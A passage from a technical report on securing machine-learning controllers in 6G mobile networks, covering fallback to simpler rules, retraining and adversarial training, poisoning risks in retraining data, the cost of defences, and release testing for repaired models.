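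The other problem is delay. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, points out that the 3GPP work plans set no limit on how long a switch or fallback may take. Kumar simulated a single cell whose conditions changed just as a new controller took over from a trusted one, and repeated this with 150 new controllers of varying quality. When the cell could not return to the old controller, it accumulated an average of 47.0 units of service violations. Returning to the old controller when performance fell below a threshold cut this to 20.5. Blending the two controllers, and reducing the new one's weight whenever the cell became less stable, cut it to 7.6.

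Most of the benefit disappeared when the corrective commands arrived late. With a delay of five control steps, the threshold method was almost useless, at 46.3, and blending had risen to 35.0. With a delay of 40 steps, blending reached 44.4. The simulation doesn't convert steps into milliseconds, so it doesn't show how fast a real network must respond. It does show that an operator should measure the whole delay, from the first bad decision to the moment the fallback takes effect, and that a gradual handover of control tolerates delay better than a sudden one.

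### When an attacker triggers the fallback

An attacker may be able to deny users the benefit of a model without making it fail. If unfamiliar traffic makes the operator switch the model off, the attacker can send such traffic at any time. Kumar similarly describes the effect of a forged fallback command as a loss of the benefit of AI. Integrity and freshness checks can prevent forged or replayed commands, but not a fallback triggered by unfamiliar traffic from valid phones, because the operator itself decides to switch the model off.

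How much this matters depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose that a simple rule, which moves a device only when its signal is weak, carries 5% less traffic than the steering model on an ordinary evening. In the two-cell example, that is 703 megabits per second instead of 740. Three wrong decisions based on the stale report left the cells carrying 524. A second of needless fallback therefore costs 37 megabits, and a second under the misled model costs 216. If p is the probability that the model is failing, falling back is the better choice when:

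216p > 37, or p > 0.17

So the operator should fall back whenever there is more than about a one in six chance that something is wrong with the model. If the rule carried 20% less traffic than the model, the operator would need to be 69% sure that something was wrong. An operator with a poor fallback will hesitate to use it, and an attacker gains more by triggering it.

The same figures support falling back one cell or one small group at a time. Using the rule in six such pairs of cells does slightly more harm than leaving the misled model in charge of one pair. If the operator responded to trouble in one pair by switching off the model in all 1,000 cells, the fallback in the unaffected cells would do about 86 times as much harm as the attack. A wider fallback makes sense only if the failure appears in many places, or if the operator knows that the attacker can reproduce it anywhere.

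Requiring sustained evidence makes the fallback harder to trigger. The operator might wait for ten seconds of poor decisions, or for both an unfamiliar input and a drop in service. Waiting is harmful if the model can move 30% of a cell's devices every second, but with the limit of 10% a minute, only 2% of traffic is lost in the first minute. Action limits therefore give the operator time to gather evidence before triggering the fallback.

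Even so, automatic fallback can tolerate more false alarms than staff can. The hypothetical detector described earlier produced about 1,440 bursts of false alarms a day, enough to keep 15 engineers busy. If each burst put one cell into fallback for ten minutes, cells would spend 1% of their time on the rule, and the network would lose about 0.05% of its traffic.

The return to the model needs as much thought as the switch away from it. If ten seconds of odd traffic causes ten minutes of fallback, an attacker can keep a cell on the fallback rule by sending such traffic for one sixtieth of the time. If the fallback is very short, the attacker can make control switch back and forth between the model and the rule, which may be worse for users than staying with either. A reasonable compromise is to run the model without applying its decisions, compare them with reference answers, and return control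 gradually once the decisions have been good for several minutes. An engineer should examine any cell that falls back repeatedly.

The fallback also has to be fast and independent of the inputs that caused the model to fail. For the beam-shaping task in Liu and Yang's study, a neural network took about 15 milliseconds per calculation, while the conventional algorithm took 5.5 seconds on the same processor, too slow to take over in a live cell. A rule that sends devices to the least loaded neighbour is fast, but a stale load report would cause the same error in the rule as in the model. Kumar notes that an attacker who blocks a genuine fallback command keeps a bad model running, so each node should be able to fall back by itself when it detects a failure or loses contact. The operator can keep the fallback usable by running it in a few cells every week and planning enough capacity for the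 network to run on it.

### Retraining on the failures

The obvious repair is to add the failed cases to the training data, but 300 of them among a million samples would hardly change the model. The tester can therefore generate many variations of each failure on the testbed, label them with reference answers, and give them more weight:

L = (1 − λ) L_old + λ L_failed

L_old is the model's average error on the original data, L_failed is its average error on the failed cases, and λ is the weight on the failures. With λ at 0.05, the failed cases count for 5% of the total error. If λ is too small, the model will still fail on those cases, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at ordinary traffic. The tester should try several values, and keep some variations out of training to check that the model hasn't just memorised the rest.

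In *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much accuracy retraining can recover. They trained five models to compress channel reports in one simulated setting and tested them in others. The settings were city streets, a conference room, a factory and a motorway. On the streets, the best model from the conference room had over 400 times its usual error. After further training on street data, its error was slightly lower than that of the same type of model trained on street data from the start.

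Starting from the factory model instead, however, left the error on the streets about 14 times that of a model trained there from the beginning. This is relevant to a draft amendment, 3GPP's *Rel 19 CR TS 28.105 Fixing use case ambiguities and descriptions*, which would let the repair of a degraded model start from a related model trained for another context. An operator doing this should train a fresh model for comparison. The repairs also used about 50,000 samples from the new setting, far more than an operator is likely to find through a barrage test alone.

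Adding known failures repairs only the gaps that testers have found. To cover others, developers can vary the simulated conditions widely during training. For the steering function, they might vary the load, the speed of the devices, the number of neighbouring cells, and the delay and loss of reports. The pole-balancing experiment described earlier supports this approach, since training with simulated delays and losses prevented most of the drop in performance over poor Wi-Fi. But if the range is too wide, much of the training covers situations that will never occur, and the model may become overcautious in common ones.

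Training on progressively harder examples can make a wide range of conditions more manageable. Developers start with conditions the model handles and extend them in small steps, such as from 150 devices in a cell to 200 and then 250. As in testing, difficulty should be measured by the gap between the model's result and a reference answer, not by poor service alone. Xia and colleagues designed their search to choose training examples this way.

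### An experiment with adversarial training

Liu and Yang combined these ideas in a 2025 study of wireless resource allocation. Their models had to shape the signals of a 16-antenna base station serving four users, to maximize the total data rate while giving each user a minimum rate. All 100,000 training samples came from one simple kind of radio channel, in which signals arrive by many scattered paths and no path dominates.

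After some ordinary training, the researchers used the gradient method described earlier to make each sample slightly harder for the model, then trained the model on the result. They repeated these two steps until they had done them five times. They didn't need data from any other kind of channel.

They then tested three types of neural network, without further training, on channels that the networks had never seen. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of the data rate that a conventional algorithm achieved:

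| Network and test channel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, users' channels closely correlated | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| Convolutional network, street-level cell with a clear line of sight | 74.2% | 82.7% |
| Convolutional network, street-level cell without one | 69.4% | 77.3% |

Gains across the study were roughly 5 to 20 percentage points, and were smallest where ordinary training already worked well. On a channel with one strong direct path, for example, a recursive graph network gained 4.7 points, and the share of cases that broke the minimum-rate rule fell by 4.9 points. Its performance on the familiar channel stayed about the same. Two older methods of adversarial training gave only marginal gains, and did worse on channels close to the familiar one.

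These gains are useful, but they come from a single task in simulation. The method also needs a formula for service quality, which the steering function probably lacks. The adversarial stage increases the computation needed for training about sixfold. Some networks remained weak even after adversarial training. With only two signal paths per user, the convolutional network reached 70.3% of the conventional algorithm's rate.

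More importantly for security, Liu and Yang chose the test channels in advance and didn't search for new failures in the retrained models. Such a search matters because the repaired Go programs described earlier stopped the original attack but then lost to a new one. Liu and Yang's results show that a model can become much better in conditions it wasn't trained for, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to find conditions where the model still fails.

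### Why attack traffic is dangerous training data

Retraining a model on traffic recorded during an attack is risky, because the attacker chose the traffic and may have influenced the outcomes recorded with it. The false phone reports that Groen and colleagues describe, for example, would teach any application trained on them to make worse decisions, and an anomaly detector could learn that the attack is normal. Operators may still want to use the recording because it captures exactly the situation their model handles badly. Some designs would retrain on it automatically, such as the security system that Hussain and colleagues propose, which learns continuously from the network it protects.

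Training data for rare situations is the easiest to poison. Suppose the hypothetical operator retrains its steering model on the last 14 days of traffic, and a situation occurs naturally in one decision in a million. The 1,000 cells would record about 1,210 natural examples. An attacker who creates the situation in one cell for an hour each night would add 50,400. That is 98% of the examples of that situation but only 0.004% of the whole training set, so the attack would not show up in a check on the overall data. An under-trained use case is therefore also a good target for poisoning, and a barrage attack can become a poisoning attack without any change in the traffic.

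Quarantine keeps suspicious data out of training until someone has examined it. The operator could hold back everything from a cell for an hour before and after an alarm or a fallback. This only works for attacks that someone detects, and it also holds back data from genuine but unusual events, such as unexpected crowds. If the operator never released that data, the model would never learn to handle them.

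Provenance checks protect against some undetected attacks. For each sample, the operator records the cell, the time, the software version and the equipment that measured it, and protects the record against changes. The operator can then limit how much any one cell contributes to each combination in the coverage table. With a limit of 10%, the attacker in the example could add only about 134 samples instead of 50,400. The attacker could still spread the attack over many cells, but that would take more phones and travel. ETSI's specification partly supports this approach, since it lets the operator give the training system information about the distribution of the data and the use of outliers.

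Before release, the operator should test the retrained model on trusted data collected earlier and never used for training. If the new version does worse than the old one on some group of situations, the new data may be at fault. However, the trusted data will probably contain few examples of the rare situation that the attacker chose, so the test is least reliable for that situation.

The safest approach is to keep the attack data out of training and use it only to work out which conditions caused the failure. The tester then recreates those conditions on the testbed with test subscriptions and labels the results with reference answers. The model can learn the situation from these results without learning from outcomes the attacker manipulated. ETSI's report on AI security in telecoms also favours a separate testbed for new models, and says that models in training are kept decoupled from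 the systems they will eventually control.

### Weighing the cost of defences

All of these defences cost money, and some make the model slightly worse. A 2025 framework from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, offers a way to choose among them. Sanon, Sant and Schotten, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, multiply the probability of an attack by its cost, and sort attacks into four groups:

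- Realistic attacks are likely enough and harmful enough to justify a robust model, meaning one trained to resist manipulated inputs.
- Solvable attacks are practical, but cheaper measures can control them.
- Unrealistic attacks are unlikely unless the operator is negligent.
- Impractical attacks cost the attacker more than they are worth.

Their main argument for restraint is that robust models can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to develop as ordinary ones, and are often less accurate on normal inputs. In their example, a model is 95% accurate on normal inputs, and 1% of its inputs are adversarial. If it gets all the adversarial inputs wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%. A robust model has to be at least that accurate overall to be worth using.

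The calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, a robust model would be worth using even at about 86% accuracy. The averages also understate attacks concentrated in one place. An hour of bad decisions in one cell is only 0.004% of the steering function's decisions that day, so by this measure, preventing it would justify almost no loss of accuracy, even though it could seriously affect users in that cell. An operator should therefore estimate the harm from a whole attack, including harm to emergency calls or a major customer, rather than the harm from an average error.

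The sorting also needs care because it relies on published research and the researchers' judgement, and Sanon and colleagues say there is little real-world data. Several of the attacks they call realistic require full access to the model, which few outsiders would have. They don't classify barrage or replay attacks on under-trained use cases. These attacks would probably count as solvable in their scheme, since action limits and a good fallback can contain the harm without a robust model. Query limits, which the framework recommends against some other attacks, would help less, because phones don't control how often the steering function makes a decision.

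Suppose the operator estimates a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost €200,000, an expected loss of €20,000 a year. If action limits and local fallback prevent 90% of the harm, they are worth up to €18,000 a year. A robust model that prevents half of the remaining harm is worth only another €1,000 a year, compared with €10,000 if the operator had no other defences. The operator should therefore start with the cheap, general measures and judge expensive retraining by what it adds to them. Retraining may still pay for itself if it also improves service when there is no attack, as wider training coverage often does.

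### Deciding whether to release the repaired model

A repaired model can fail where the old one worked. 3GPP's four standard tests of generalisation, which Gao and colleagues describe, are a useful start. The first trains and tests the model on the same kind of data, the second trains it on one kind and tests it on another, the third retrains it on the second kind before testing it there, and the fourth trains it on a mixture. The third test covers only the conditions the model was retrained for, so the operator also has to check whether the model has forgotten the old ones.

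For the steering function, the release tests might be:

| Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic from cells held back from training | Service no worse than with the current version, overall and in each main type of cell |
| New variations of the failure that prompted the repair | No failures in 300 independent tests |
| Every failure found in earlier versions | None returns |
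| A new guided search, at least as long as the one that found the original failure | No failure that an outsider on the access map could cause |
| Replayed rushes and stale reports | Losses stay below the agreed threshold |
| Fallback drill, with commands delayed or blocked | The rule takes over in time, and control doesn't bounce back and forth |

Of these tests, operators will be most tempted to skip the guided search, because it can always find a new failure. If only a well-placed insider could cause that failure, the operator might reasonably release the model with a tighter action limit and a note of the problem, but the repair isn't finished if someone with 20 phones could cause it.

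The head of network operations should sign the release, since that person answers for the service, but only if the model's developers and the security team both agree. Requiring both to agree prevents the problem described at the beginning, where each team could treat an under-trained use case as the other's job. The record should list the model version, its training data, the test results, any known failures the operator has accepted, and the fallback. Automatic loading, which the 3GPP specification allows, is hard to justify for a version retrained on live traffic that outsiders can influence.

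The operator can then activate the new version in ten cells, then 100, then all 1,000, keeping the old version ready. This will catch installation faults and faults that appear in common traffic. The operator won't learn much about rare situations, which may not occur at all during the trial.

Approval should also expire. The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the model, its inputs, its action limits or its fallback, and after an attack or an unexplained failure. It should do the same when new kinds of device or new applications on the controller appear, or when the network changes, since one test network failed after gaining a single cell. If none of these happens, it should still retest at a fixed interval, perhaps every three months, to catch slow changes that nobody has noticed.
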